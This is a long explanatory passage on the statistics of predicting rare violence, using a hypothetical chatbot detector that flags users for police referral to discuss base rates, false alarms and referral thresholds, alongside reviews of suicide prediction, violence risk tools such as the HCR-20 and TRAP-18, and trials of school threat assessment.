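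Two reviews can get closer to this because their likelihood ratios multiply, provided that they are independent. This means that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless user whom the detector wrongly flagged than any other harmless user, and that the reviewer's mistakes about real attackers are equally unrelated to the detector's. Suppose that reviewers confirm 80 per cent of the true flags and dismiss 95 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 5,760 true flags and 399,996 false ones, so the positive predictive value rises from 0.09 to 1.4 per cent, or about one in 70. However, the reviewers also dismiss 1,440 attackers whom the detector had flagged.

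Reviewers who read the same text as the detector are unlikely to be independent of it. A convincing murder scene in a novel may alarm both for the same reason. A reviewer who could clear 95 per cent of ordinary users might clear only half of the ordinary users who are flagged, because the detector has already picked out those who look worst. Then 3,999,960 false flags would remain along with the 5,760 true ones, and the positive predictive value would be 0.14 per cent, or about one in 695.

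A human reader who sees months of conversation still adds information if the detector saw only one message. But a police record, a firearms licence or a worried sister's account would add more, because none of them depends on what the user typed. A second AI model reading the same transcript would probably add less, especially if it was trained on similar data.

Checking the eight million flags in the example would also take about 370 full-time reviewers a year, at five minutes per flag. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, similarly warns that a surplus of false reports from suicide detection could overwhelm the systems that receive them.

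### Meehl and Rosen's argument

Psychologists noticed the problem in the 1950s. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen used suicide to illustrate limits that apply to predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) that a psychological test is efficient only if clinicians who use it make more correct decisions than they could by relying on base rates alone.

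This standard is hard to meet when the outcome is rare. In the chatbot example, someone who predicted that no user would attack anyone would be wrong 8,000 times. The detector is wrong 8,000,720 times, including the 800 attackers it misses. It classifies about 99 per cent of users correctly, yet makes about a thousand times as many errors as someone using no detector. Meehl and Rosen also complained that published work on tests almost never gave the base rate, so readers could not tell whether a test improved on it.

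Their standard counts every error equally, but almost everyone thinks failing to stop a murder is worse than reading a novelist's chats for no reason. Predicting that nobody will attack produces few errors, but all of them are missed attacks. To decide whether to act on a flag, a company therefore has to compare the harm each kind of mistake does.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone. Let C be the cost of a wrongful referral, and B the net benefit of a correct one. A referral has a probability p of producing the benefit B and a probability 1 − p of imposing the cost C. On average it does more good than harm when:

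p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the company should refer the user when:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

If a correct referral does 99 times as much good as a wrongful one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1 per cent. Anyone who accepts that ratio also accepts sending the police to as many as 99 harmless people for each person who would have attacked.

B is smaller than the full value of preventing an attack, because a correct referral does not always prevent one. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have often failed to respond properly to reports. If the police stopped only one in ten of the attacks they were correctly warned about, B would be about a tenth as large as if they stopped them all, and the threshold would be close to ten times higher. C includes the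 fear caused to families, the danger of sending armed police to an unstable person, and the harm done when users stop confiding in a chatbot once they know they might be reported.

A gentler response can have a much lower threshold. Suppose the model replies with concern, suggests somebody to talk to and withholds a few details. If this does a thousandth of the harm of a mistaken police visit but prevents a fiftieth as many attacks, its threshold is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 1.98), or about 0.05 per cent. The probability after the detector's first flag, 0.09 per cent, justifies a careful reply but is far below the 1 per cent threshold for a police visit. An independent review would raise the probability to 1.4 per cent, just over that threshold, whereas a review of the same text would raise it only to 0.14 per cent.

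Even in the independent case, the formula applies to each referral separately. More than 400,000 users would pass the threshold, while OpenAI has publicly announced a little over 200 referrals in total so far. Police who received hundreds of thousands of reports could not properly investigate most of them, which would raise C, lower B and push the threshold up.

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) used a model to calculate thresholds for two ways of preventing suicide attempts among American adults who had a family doctor. A safety plan with follow-up telephone calls cost $96 a year and reduced attempts by 17 per cent, while cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53 per cent. The plan and calls were worth their cost if at least 0.8 per cent of flagged patients would otherwise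 attempt suicide, and the threshold for therapy was 1.7 per cent.

Therapy cost eleven times as much, but its threshold was only about twice as high because it also prevented more attempts. Both thresholds are low partly because the model did not include the distress of patients wrongly flagged. That simplification may be reasonable for a telephone call, but it would leave out much of the harm of an unexpected police visit.

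### What happened when researchers tried to predict suicide

Researchers have far more data on suicide than on targeted violence. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the algorithms typically flagged slightly under half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. They correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the others. Their likelihood ratios were between about 6 and 10, so the imaginary chatbot detector's ratio was at least nine times as high.

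The same algorithm gives very different results in different populations. Spittal and colleagues calculate that an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a positive predictive value of 0.1 per cent for suicide in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies that way each year. Among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, the value is 17 per cent for suicide and 66 per cent for repeated self-harm, which is higher because 16 per cent of this group harm themselves again within a year.

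Study design can hide the problem when researchers choose equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, as in the studies of letters to public figures. For self-harm, studies that compared selected cases with selected controls also reported a sensitivity of 82 per cent, against 46 per cent in studies that followed whole groups. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, had already reached a similar position in its 2022 guideline on self-harm. NICE tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or send home, and not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. It says staff should ask what each person needs, and mental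 health professionals should still write a formulation. This approach keeps the explanatory part of structured professional judgment but drops the final risk category.

The committee feared that a low score would keep patients from getting help they needed. It also thought that a category makes risk look fixed when it changes. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that the committee's evidence review included only two studies, both of which compared the judgments of different kinds of staff. The committee relied on its own experience to assess the harms of risk tools. Clinicians also turn patients away without using any tool, and no study shows which practice leads to more refusals. Seyedsalehi and Fazel particularly criticize NHS England for extending the advice to all mental health patients in 2025 without a new review. Fazel helped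 develop several of the tools, which the article declares as a competing interest.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel had argued earlier, in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), that critics put too much weight on positive predictive value, because a low value may not matter if a flag leads to something harmless and helpful. This is the same reasoning as the cost-based threshold, and it is sound. But it does not answer Spittal and colleagues' point that more than half of the people who later die or harm themselves score as low risk, and would miss any help that depended on the score.

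A hospital that rations care by score mainly harms the people it wrongly labels low risk, while a company that calls the police mainly harms those it wrongly labels dangerous. The case against using scores to withhold therapy therefore does not settle whether a company should refer users to the police. However, low positive predictive values are a more serious problem for referrals, because the response can itself do harm.

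### A more common signal

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The 0.15 per cent rate is 150 times the rate of future attackers assumed in the example. If a detector had the same 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, 12 per cent of the people it flagged would be correctly flagged.

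The two rates measure different things. OpenAI counted what people wrote, so a clinician can check a flag by reading the conversation. A flag for future violence cannot be checked that way, because it predicts something that may never happen. The 0.15 per cent is not a rate of suicide attempts either, and most people who write about suicide do not die by it.

The estimate is uncertain, since OpenAI says that small differences in how it measures such uncommon conversations can change the numbers significantly. It also accepts some false positives in order to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But ChatGPT normally responds by pointing the user towards a crisis line, and being wrong about seven people in eight is tolerable when the mistake only gives them a few unnecessary sentences to read.

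### Prevention and prediction

Threat assessors often reply that this arithmetic doesn't apply to them because, as the Secret Service insists, their aim is to prevent violence, not predict it. A unit can arrange treatment or have guns locked away without deciding what the person would otherwise have done.

Threat assessment can be useful even when its positive predictive value is low. Many of the responses are justified at a low probability of violence, since help with a job or an illness is worth having even if the person was never dangerous. Each step also brings in new evidence. And cases usually begin because someone is afraid of what a person they know might do, so the base rate among people who reach a threat assessment unit should be much higher than among all users of a chatbot.

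Assessors who aim to prevent violence still have to judge how likely it is. A unit with forty reports and three investigators has to choose which reports to pursue, and a judge who orders the removal of someone's guns needs a reason to think that this person is more dangerous than most. These are judgments about future behaviour, even if nobody writes down a percentage. They need to be more accurate when the intervention is less welcome. Calling its monitoring "prevention" therefore does little to reduce an AI company's need for accuracy if all it can do is ban the user or call the police.

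### What the calculation leaves out

The base rate is the largest gap, because chatbot users differ from the general population and the rate depends heavily on whether "serious violence" means mass shootings or any planned assault. Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because researchers know of only a few attackers whose chat logs they could test a detector on. Specificity is easier to estimate, because almost everyone in a large sample of ordinary users is harmless, but the sample must include the novelists, gamers and angry former employees who cause most of the false alarms.

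Rare outcomes also make it hard to build better tools. Fanshawe and Fazel suggest at least ten outcome events for every risk factor researchers examine. They cite one suicide study that examined 2,978 factors with 222 events. Even the FBI's 63 active shooters would support only about six factors by that rule.

Intervention makes a detector's accuracy even harder to measure. Suppose that police visit 100 flagged people, ten of whom would have attacked, and stop six of them. Only four attacks follow, so the observed positive predictive value is 4 per cent, although the true value was 10 per cent. The more attacks the police prevent, the less accurate the flags appear. An intervention could also provoke someone who would otherwise have done nothing, which would make the detector look more accurate than it was.

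Finally, a positive predictive value is an average over everybody a method flags. One user may have written a vague threat during a bad evening, while another names a former partner, describes her route home and mentions buying a gun that morning. It would be wrong to assign both a one in 1,112 chance of violence. Seyedsalehi and Fazel prefer tools that give each person a probability, which researchers can test for calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the people it puts at 5 per cent will go on to have the outcome. Nobody has the outcome data to run that test for violence among chatbot users. A reviewer who reads the second user's messages should still treat them as an emergency, because so few harmless people write anything like them.

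## Accuracy studies of structured and unstructured judgment

A reviewer who reads a worrying conversation and decides that it is an emergency is relying on unstructured judgment. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether a formula or a fixed procedure would do better. Structure is favoured, but its advantage is modest, and nearly all the evidence comes from studies of patients and offenders rather than people planning an attack.

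### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of combining information about a person. A clinician can weigh it informally, or someone can apply an explicit rule, such as an equation or a table. Both methods can use the same interview notes and test scores. Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared the two. The rule did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one, according to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021).

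Grove and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale in 2000, using 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rule was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the clinician in eight, while the other 65 showed little difference. On average, the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate. Clinicians did worst relative to the rules when they had only an interview to rely on.

In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous comparisons, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than the practitioners. The gap was smaller when practitioners knew how common the outcome was. They described the evidence for statistical methods as "not overwhelming" and urged both sides of the debate to moderate their claims.

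Hundreds of papers on violence risk cite these two meta-analyses, though neither has much to do with violence. Viljoen and colleagues point out that each included ten or fewer studies of offending, and that those studies tested statistical models built for research rather than tools that clinicians used. They also note that nobody has properly tested why structure helps. A fixed list might help assessors focus on the right facts, weigh each fact sensibly, or avoid forming a first impression and then looking for support for it.

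### Clinicians' predictions of violence

Early research suggested that clinicians were very poor at predicting violence. In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most one time in three. In 1983 the American Psychiatric Association cited such findings before the US Supreme Court and argued that psychiatrists should not testify about a defendant's long-term dangerousness, but the Court rejected the argument.

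However, many of the early studies had not recorded any predictions. Researchers looked at whether a hospital or parole board had released someone and assumed that it kept the people it thought were dangerous. But officials also consider how much punishment a person deserves and how much room the jail has.

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) asked clinicians in the psychiatric emergency department of a city hospital to rate how likely each patient was to be violent towards others. The researchers then followed 357 patients who had worried the clinicians and 357 who had not, matched for sex, race, age and whether the hospital had admitted them. For six months they checked official records and interviewed the patients and people who knew them.

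Of the patients who had worried the clinicians, 53 per cent were violent, compared with 36 per cent of the others. The clinicians' concern therefore had some predictive value, which patients' histories of violence did not fully explain. But the clinicians missed many patients who became violent, and their predictions about women were no better than chance because they underestimated how often women would be violent.

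These rates are high because the researchers counted ordinary assaults and asked people about them, whereas earlier studies had often relied on arrests. The study shows that experienced staff who have met a patient can predict common violence over a few months somewhat better than chance. Gardner and colleagues later compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones and found the statistical ones more accurate.

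### How an assessor uses the HCR-20

The HCR-20 is among the most widely used structured professional judgment tools for general violence. It is named for its 20 historical, clinical and risk management factors. Suppose a psychologist uses the current version to assess a man who stabbed a flatmate during a psychotic episode and is about to leave hospital.

The psychologist first reads the hospital and police files and interviews the man and his sister. The psychologist then rates each factor as present, partly present or absent, and leaves a factor out if there is too little evidence to rate it. *Violence risk assessment of Sovereign Citizens* (Vargen and Challacombe, 2023) lists the ten historical factors as past problems with violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental illness, personality disorder, trauma, violent attitudes, and response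 to treatment or supervision. The five clinical factors cover recent functioning, such as insight and thoughts of violence. The five risk management factors cover the future, such as whether he will have access to services and cooperate with them.

The psychologist then rates how relevant each factor is to this man's violence. The man may have lost several jobs and use a lot of cannabis. If he has only been violent after heavy cannabis use, and losing a job has never led to trouble, the cannabis is highly relevant and the employment record is not.

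These ratings inform a formulation, which explains why he might be violent again. When he uses cannabis, he stops taking his medication. He then comes to believe that the people he lives with are poisoning him, and he attacks them, thinking he is defending himself.

The psychologist uses the formulation to imagine several scenarios. The man might attack a new flatmate in much the same way. He might carry a knife outside and hurt a stranger, or attack his sister if she takes over his care. For each scenario, the psychologist considers how likely and serious the violence would be, how soon it could happen, and what the people around the man would notice first.

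The management plan follows from the scenarios. It might include long-acting injections in place of tablets, a flat of his own, regular drug tests, and a number for his sister to call if he starts to talk about poison. Finally, the psychologist decides how urgently the case needs attention and sets a review date, which a missed injection would bring forward.

With an actuarial tool, the psychologist would score the items, look up the total and stop there. Roychowdhury and Adshead note that some items in actuarial tools still require clinical judgment. One actuarial tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), is based on data from men at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Most of its items concern the past, so the man's score would barely change if he moved into a flat of his own.

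### How accurate the tools are

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, cite pooled AUCs for two common tools, 0.70 for the HCR-20 and 0.74 for the VRAG. These values mean that if you pair a person who became violent with one who did not, the nonviolent person has the higher risk score in about three pairs out of ten. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 publications on 36 tools, covering 10,460 patients,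 and found mixed performance.

An AUC does not show how many of the people a tool flags will be violent. Fazel and colleagues addressed this in a 2012 BMJ meta-analysis. The National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* reports that it covered 24,827 people in 13 countries, 24 per cent of whom offended over an average of 50 months. Of the people violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, typically 41 per cent went on to offend violently, while 91 per cent of those rated low risk did not.

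Across the studies, the violence tools flagged 92 per cent of the people who became violent (their sensitivity) and 64 per cent of those who did not (a specificity of 36 per cent). A flag multiplied the odds of violence by only about 1.4, whereas the imaginary chatbot detector multiplied them by 90. A low-risk rating was more informative, dividing the odds by about 4.5. Counting only high ratings as flags would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the people who became violent.

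The 41 per cent looks uncomfortably close to the one-in-three success rate that had discredited clinicians in the 1980s. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* makes the related objection that it is too simple to say modern instruments predict better than practitioners. But the two percentages can't settle the question, because each depends on how common violence was in the group and how long researchers followed it. A fair test has to apply both methods to similar people.

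### Testing both methods on the same people

Viljoen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews and the 46 studies of unstructured judgment they included, which covered 11,174 people. Only 12 of these studies compared unstructured judgment with a risk assessment tool in the same sample. Two-thirds of the 46 dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 41 had a high risk of bias.

Some of the flaws made clinicians look less accurate than they were. In most of the studies, clinicians made their judgments during ordinary work, while researchers did the structured ratings and had no role in anyone's care. A clinician who thinks a patient is dangerous can increase the medication or arrange closer supervision. If that prevents an assault, the study counts the clinician's prediction as wrong.

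Other flaws made statistical models look more accurate than they were. Researchers often tested a model on the same people whose data they had used to build it. One early meta-analysis found that such models had an average AUC of 0.89, which fell to 0.71 when researchers tested them on new people.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) therefore carried out a new meta-analysis restricted to direct comparisons, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. They found 31 such studies, containing 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and held across populations and settings.

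The meta-analysis is the best evidence available that structure helps, but it concerns the tools' total scores, which leave out the formulation, the scenarios and the assessor's final judgment. It therefore supports a fixed list of factors more strongly than the professional judgment that follows it. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the research, actuarial and structured judgment tools did not differ significantly in accuracy.

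Two experiments with ordinary people suggest why a reviewer's experience might not help much. Dressel and Farid (2018) paid people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend. The participants did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use, but they were told after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment without the feedback, and the tools did significantly better than the people. Clinicians seldom find out whether their predictions came true. Someone who reviews chatbot conversations would have the same problem, since most of the users they worry about will leave the chat and the reviewer won't learn what they did.

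### Agreement between assessors

A tool cannot be very accurate if two assessors who read the same file reach different ratings. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Published results for the TRAP-18, the tool that includes Meloy's eight warning behaviours, vary widely. Acklin and colleagues compare two of them. A 2015 study of 22 European terrorists reported an average kappa of 0.895. In a 2023 study of Sovereign Citizens, Americans who reject the government's authority over them, Vargen and Challacombe reported coefficients from 0.20 to 0.63.

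The first figure is an average and the second is a range. Vargen and Challacombe also used a different statistic, the intraclass correlation. But the gap isn't only a result of how the figures were reported, because even the least reliable item in the 2015 study scored 0.69. The second figure is also the more favourable of two ranges, and comes from ratings that drew on everything known about a case, including the offence and the trial. When the raters used only information about the period before the offence, which is all an assessor trying to prevent an attack has, the coefficients ran from −0.19 to 0.60.

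Differences between the cases probably explain much of the gap. Everyone in the 2015 study had carried out a terrorist attack, and most showed 13 of the 18 items. The Sovereign Citizens included tax evaders and people who had filed false legal claims, and the public records on them often had little detail. When an article did not mention an obsession, the raters had to decide whether that meant there was none.

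These coefficients are also unreliable for rare items, such as novel aggression, which appeared in only 6 per cent of the violent Sovereign Citizens and none of the others. Suppose two raters each mark a behaviour as present in five of 100 files, but have only one of those files in common. They agree on 92 files, but would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. If each had marked the behaviour as present in 50 files and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84.

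The type of case cannot fully explain the 2023 study's lower agreement, because raters using the same tool agreed much more on overlapping cases in the earlier study it built on. In that study of 58 Sovereign Citizens, Challacombe and a different partner reached an average kappa of 0.76. The particular pair of raters and how they prepared may therefore matter a good deal.

Practitioners agreed less than researchers did when using the ERG22+, a British tool for assessing extremist offenders. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues describe a study in which two researchers with more than five years' experience of the tool rated 50 cases and reached a kappa of 0.93. Thirty-three trained practitioners then rated two cases, and their agreement was 0.47 on the first and 0.59 on the second. On the first case, experienced practitioners reached 0.55 and less experienced ones 0.29. Practitioners can reach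 higher agreement, as eight did when they tried a 13-item German checklist on six case summaries and reached 0.80.

Raters can also disagree because definitions are loose. The two human experts in Acklin and colleagues' case study agreed on all eight warning behaviours but reached a kappa of only 0.58 on the ten longer-term characteristics. One expert thought a man who sent emails and posted on social media depended on an online community. The other did not, because the man only broadcast his views and nobody seemed to answer. They also disagreed about whether a man who had married four times had failed to form a lasting relationship.

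Vargen and Challacombe rated every case separately, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one answer. They recommend this approach and note that threat assessors often work in teams anyway. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it can also hide how uncertain a rating is, because the final record leaves out the original disagreement.

### Who tests the tools and on whom

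People who develop a tool often test it too. Meloy, for example, is an author of most of the studies that test the TRAP-18. Developers know their tool best, but they may also gain money or standing from good results. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues cite research showing that developers tend to report better predictive performance than independent evaluators. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, count more than 200 violence risk tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry. They advise anyone choosing one to check how well it performed on people outside the sample used to build it.

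Conflicts of interest make the size of the reported effects doubtful but do not explain all the positive results. Vargen and Challacombe did not develop the TRAP-18, and they still found higher scores among violent Sovereign Citizens, with an average of 4.6 items before the offence against 2.3 for the others. The score had a sensitivity of 74 per cent and a specificity of 64 per cent.

In their study, the raters knew who had been violent, and newspapers had often written more about the violent cases. The researchers dropped cases with too many unknown items and counted the remaining unknowns as absent. The non-violent cases had more of these gaps, so some people may have scored low only because nobody had written much about them. Hindsight also raised the average score for the whole group, from 3.7 to 5.5, once the raters could use information from the offence and afterwards.

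Another objection is that the studies rely on prisoners and psychiatric patients. Many of the factors that work well in these groups, such as earlier violence and a poor response to supervision, hardly vary among people who have never been in trouble. Most of the adult active shooters in the FBI's study had no criminal conviction, so such factors would probably have been little help in assessing them. Women are also scarce in research on extremists, making up between 2 and 14 per cent of the samples that included any.

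This objection rules out applying a tool's percentages or cut-off scores to the public. Structured judgment may well still be more accurate than unstructured judgment there, since it was in every population that Viljoen and colleagues compared. But in all of those groups, somebody already had reason to assess the risk of offending, so nobody has tested whether the advantage holds for the public.

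### The missing evidence on rare attacks

The evidence on planned attacks is thinner still. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues searched for every study published by the end of 2021 on tools that assess the risk of violent extremism. They found 20, covering six tools and 1,106 people. Thirteen concerned the TRAP-18, and three of those each examined a single attacker. None of the 20 studies was prospective: no researcher had assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues also looked at several newer papers, none of which was prospective.

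Four studies with 238 people gave a pooled correlation of 0.62 between TRAP-18 scores and extremist violence, compared with about 0.40 between HCR-20 scores and ordinary violence. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues are suspicious of the high figure because small samples and known outcomes tend to inflate results. The individual correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest came from a study of 44 homeless people with severe mental illness, in which the only two who had committed extremist violence also had the highest scores.

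Some studies compared the wrong groups. One compared attackers whom the police had stopped with attackers who had succeeded. Two of the five items that differed were more common among those who had been stopped, which may reflect how the police find plots more than who intends violence. No study tested the assessor's final rating of low, moderate or high, although five of the six tools are designed to produce one.

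Better studies would be very hard to run. Suppose that one in 500 people referred to threat assessment units would attack somebody if nobody intervened. Studying 50 attackers would mean following about 25,000 people. The units would also have to do nothing about those who looked dangerous, which no responsible unit would agree to. Researchers could still test agreement between assessors in ordinary practice, or follow more common outcomes such as stalking and assault, but neither would show how well a tool predicts a massacre.

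Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet recommend one extremism tool over another, and that officials should not base important security decisions on a tool alone. They still consider the tools useful as checklists, because the items describe many attackers and can remind an assessor to ask about something they might otherwise overlook.

An assessor could complete much more of such a checklist from some people's writing than from others'. In a study of 30 manifestos by people who had planned or carried out attacks, researchers found evidence of 4.5 of the eight warning behaviours on average. When a different team tried to rate 77 Islamist extremists from public sources, they could not score half of the 18 items in a typical case. Attackers write manifestos to explain their attacks, but most people who type something alarming to a chatbot are not trying to explain themselves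 to an assessor, so their messages would probably leave more of the checklist blank.

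## Trials of structured assessment in schools and hospitals

Even an accurate assessment prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. To learn whether structured assessment makes people safer, researchers have to compare places that use it with places that do not, ideally assigned at random. They have tried this in schools and psychiatric services, where threats and assaults are common enough to count.

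### Cornell's decision tree

After the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, Virginia became the first US state to require threat assessment in colleges, and it later extended the rule to schools, according to Mollenkamp's *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024). Many schools there already used a method, now called the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, that the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia had begun developing in 2001.

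Cornell (2020), in *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)*, explains why schools needed a method of their own. Children often make threats they do not mean, and a school has to go on educating a child who has made one. A team usually includes an administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer, though the administrator can settle a minor case alone. The team works through five steps:

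1. It interviews the student, the target and any witnesses, and writes down exactly what the student said. If nobody expressed or showed an intent to do harm, there was no threat.
2. It tries to resolve the threat as transient, which means that the student has no lasting intent to hurt anyone. Jokes are transient, and so are angry outbursts that the student takes back and can explain.
3. If that fails, it treats the threat as substantive. It protects and warns the target, contacts the parents and tries to settle the conflict. The case can end here if the threat was only to hit or fight someone, which the guidelines class as serious.
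4. A threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon is very serious. A mental health professional interviews the student, the police look for signs of planning, and the team writes a safety plan.
5. The team puts the plan into practice, stays in contact with the student and changes the plan if it is not working.

The form that teams fill in, *Threat Assessment and Response Protocol* (2021), defines threats broadly enough to include remarks that never reach the target, which threat assessors would call leakage, and behaviour that looks like preparation. If the team can't tell what the student intends, the threat counts as substantive. As in police threat assessment, an immediate response comes first in an emergency.

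Suppose Leo, who is 14, writes in a group chat that he is going to stab Sam. A classmate shows the message to the deputy head. The deputy head and the school counsellor interview all three students. Leo says he was furious because Sam had shared an embarrassing photo of him. He apologises, Sam says he was never frightened, and Sam deletes the photo. The team records the threat as transient, and the counsellor arranges to see Leo the following week.

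Now suppose that Leo refuses to explain the message, and a friend says Leo has been asking which way Sam walks home. The threat is now substantive, and it is very serious because it involves a knife. The school warns Sam and both families and keeps the boys apart. A police officer checks whether Leo has been preparing an attack, while a psychologist learns that other pupils have been bullying Leo for months. Leo returns after a few days under a plan that deals with the bullying and has him check in with a teacher every morning. The message was the same in both versions, and the school could tell them apart only by interviewing people.

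### The trial in 40 Virginia schools

*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes a randomised trial in one Virginia school district. Researchers randomly chose 20 of its 40 schools for training in the guidelines. The other 20 waited a year for training and kept zero tolerance, under which a school typically removes any student who makes a threat, whatever the circumstances. That year, staff identified 100 students who had made threats in the trained schools and 101 in the others.

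In the trained schools, 56 per cent of these students received counselling, compared with 25 per cent in the other schools. Staff met the parents of 75 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the other schools. In the trained schools, 25 per cent received a long-term suspension and 4 per cent had to move to an alternative school, compared with 49 per cent and 20 per cent in the other schools. Cornell has described the students in trained schools as about one-third as likely to receive a long suspension, but that figure is an odds ratio, and they were actually about half as likely.

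The trial is good evidence that training changed what staff did. It can't show whether training affected violence, because only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, too few to compare the groups. The training also discourages suspension, so the lower suspension rate shows that staff took the advice, but not that they had become better at recognising danger.

Studies without random assignment mostly agree. Cornell and Lovegrove compared 971 Virginia schools that had adopted the guidelines with 824 that had not, and found 19 per cent fewer long-term suspensions in the first group. But schools that choose such a method may already be less inclined to suspend students. *BTAM*, a review of school outcomes by Daviess (2026), cites a survey of 121 California high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions. Cornell has a financial interest in training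 for the guidelines, and he and his colleagues have carried out much of the research on them.

### How many students carried out their threats

Statewide records cover many more threats than the trial did, but they have no comparison group. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) analysed 1,865 threats to harm others that Virginia schools reported for 2014–15. In about 97 per cent of cases, the schools knew of no attempt to carry out the threat. Schools stopped 49 attempts, and 13 students carried out their threats, mostly in fights or assaults without serious injury. Each school could report up to five cases, including its most and least serious, so the sample does not reflect an ordinary caseload.

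Florida required all its schools to adopt the guidelines after the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland. Maeng, Cornell and colleagues (2023), in *School Threat Assessment in Florida*, collected 23,135 assessments from the 2021–22 school year, which is slightly less than one for every 100 students. For 14,345 of them, schools had recorded both how the team classified the threat and what happened next:

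| Classification | Cases | No attempt | Attempt stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious substantive | 695 | 66.0% | 21.4% | 12.5% |
| Serious substantive | 2,026 | 65.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Transient | 8,667 | 91.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| No threat | 2,957 | 96.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

About a third of the students who made substantive threats tried to carry them out, compared with 7 per cent of the rest, so the distinction helps predict attempts. However, the second group is so much larger that it still accounted for 812 of the 1,750 attempts. Treated as a flag, a substantive classification had a sensitivity of 54 per cent and a positive predictive value of 34 per cent.

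Some of the apparent misses may be errors in the records. One district accounted for 138 of the 312 transient threats that students carried out, and Maeng and colleagues suspect that some schools counted a fight that happened before the assessment. Precautions taken in response to substantive threats may also have prevented some attempts and so lowered the apparent sensitivity.

Students tried to carry out very serious and serious threats at nearly the same rate, but schools stopped 63 per cent of the attempts in the very serious cases and 46 per cent in the serious ones. Extra precautions may explain the difference. A threatened stabbing may also be easier to interrupt than a fight in a corridor.

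Daviess gives similar rates for a newer sample of 2,349 cases from five states. Students tried to carry out 29 per cent of very serious threats, 22 per cent of serious ones and 8 per cent of transient ones. The overall rate of attempts varies more, from 2.5 per cent in one Virginia sample to 17 per cent in an early Florida one, possibly because schools disagree about what counts as an attempt.

Teams also disagree about classification. When researchers classified 148 Virginia cases from the schools' written descriptions, they agreed with the school 70 per cent of the time (kappa = 0.53). In 28 of the 32 disagreements they examined closely, the school had called the threat substantive while the researchers thought it transient. The schools may have known more than they wrote down. Cornell and Maeng suggest that some teams confused a serious breach of discipline with a serious danger.

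### Why trials cannot measure the effect on mass attacks

Most of the violence in these records is fighting. Florida schools reported 33 serious injuries, defined as a broken bone or a hospital stay, though they gave no injury information for about 40 per cent of the threats that students carried out. No trial of threat assessment has been nearly large enough to show an effect on mass attacks.
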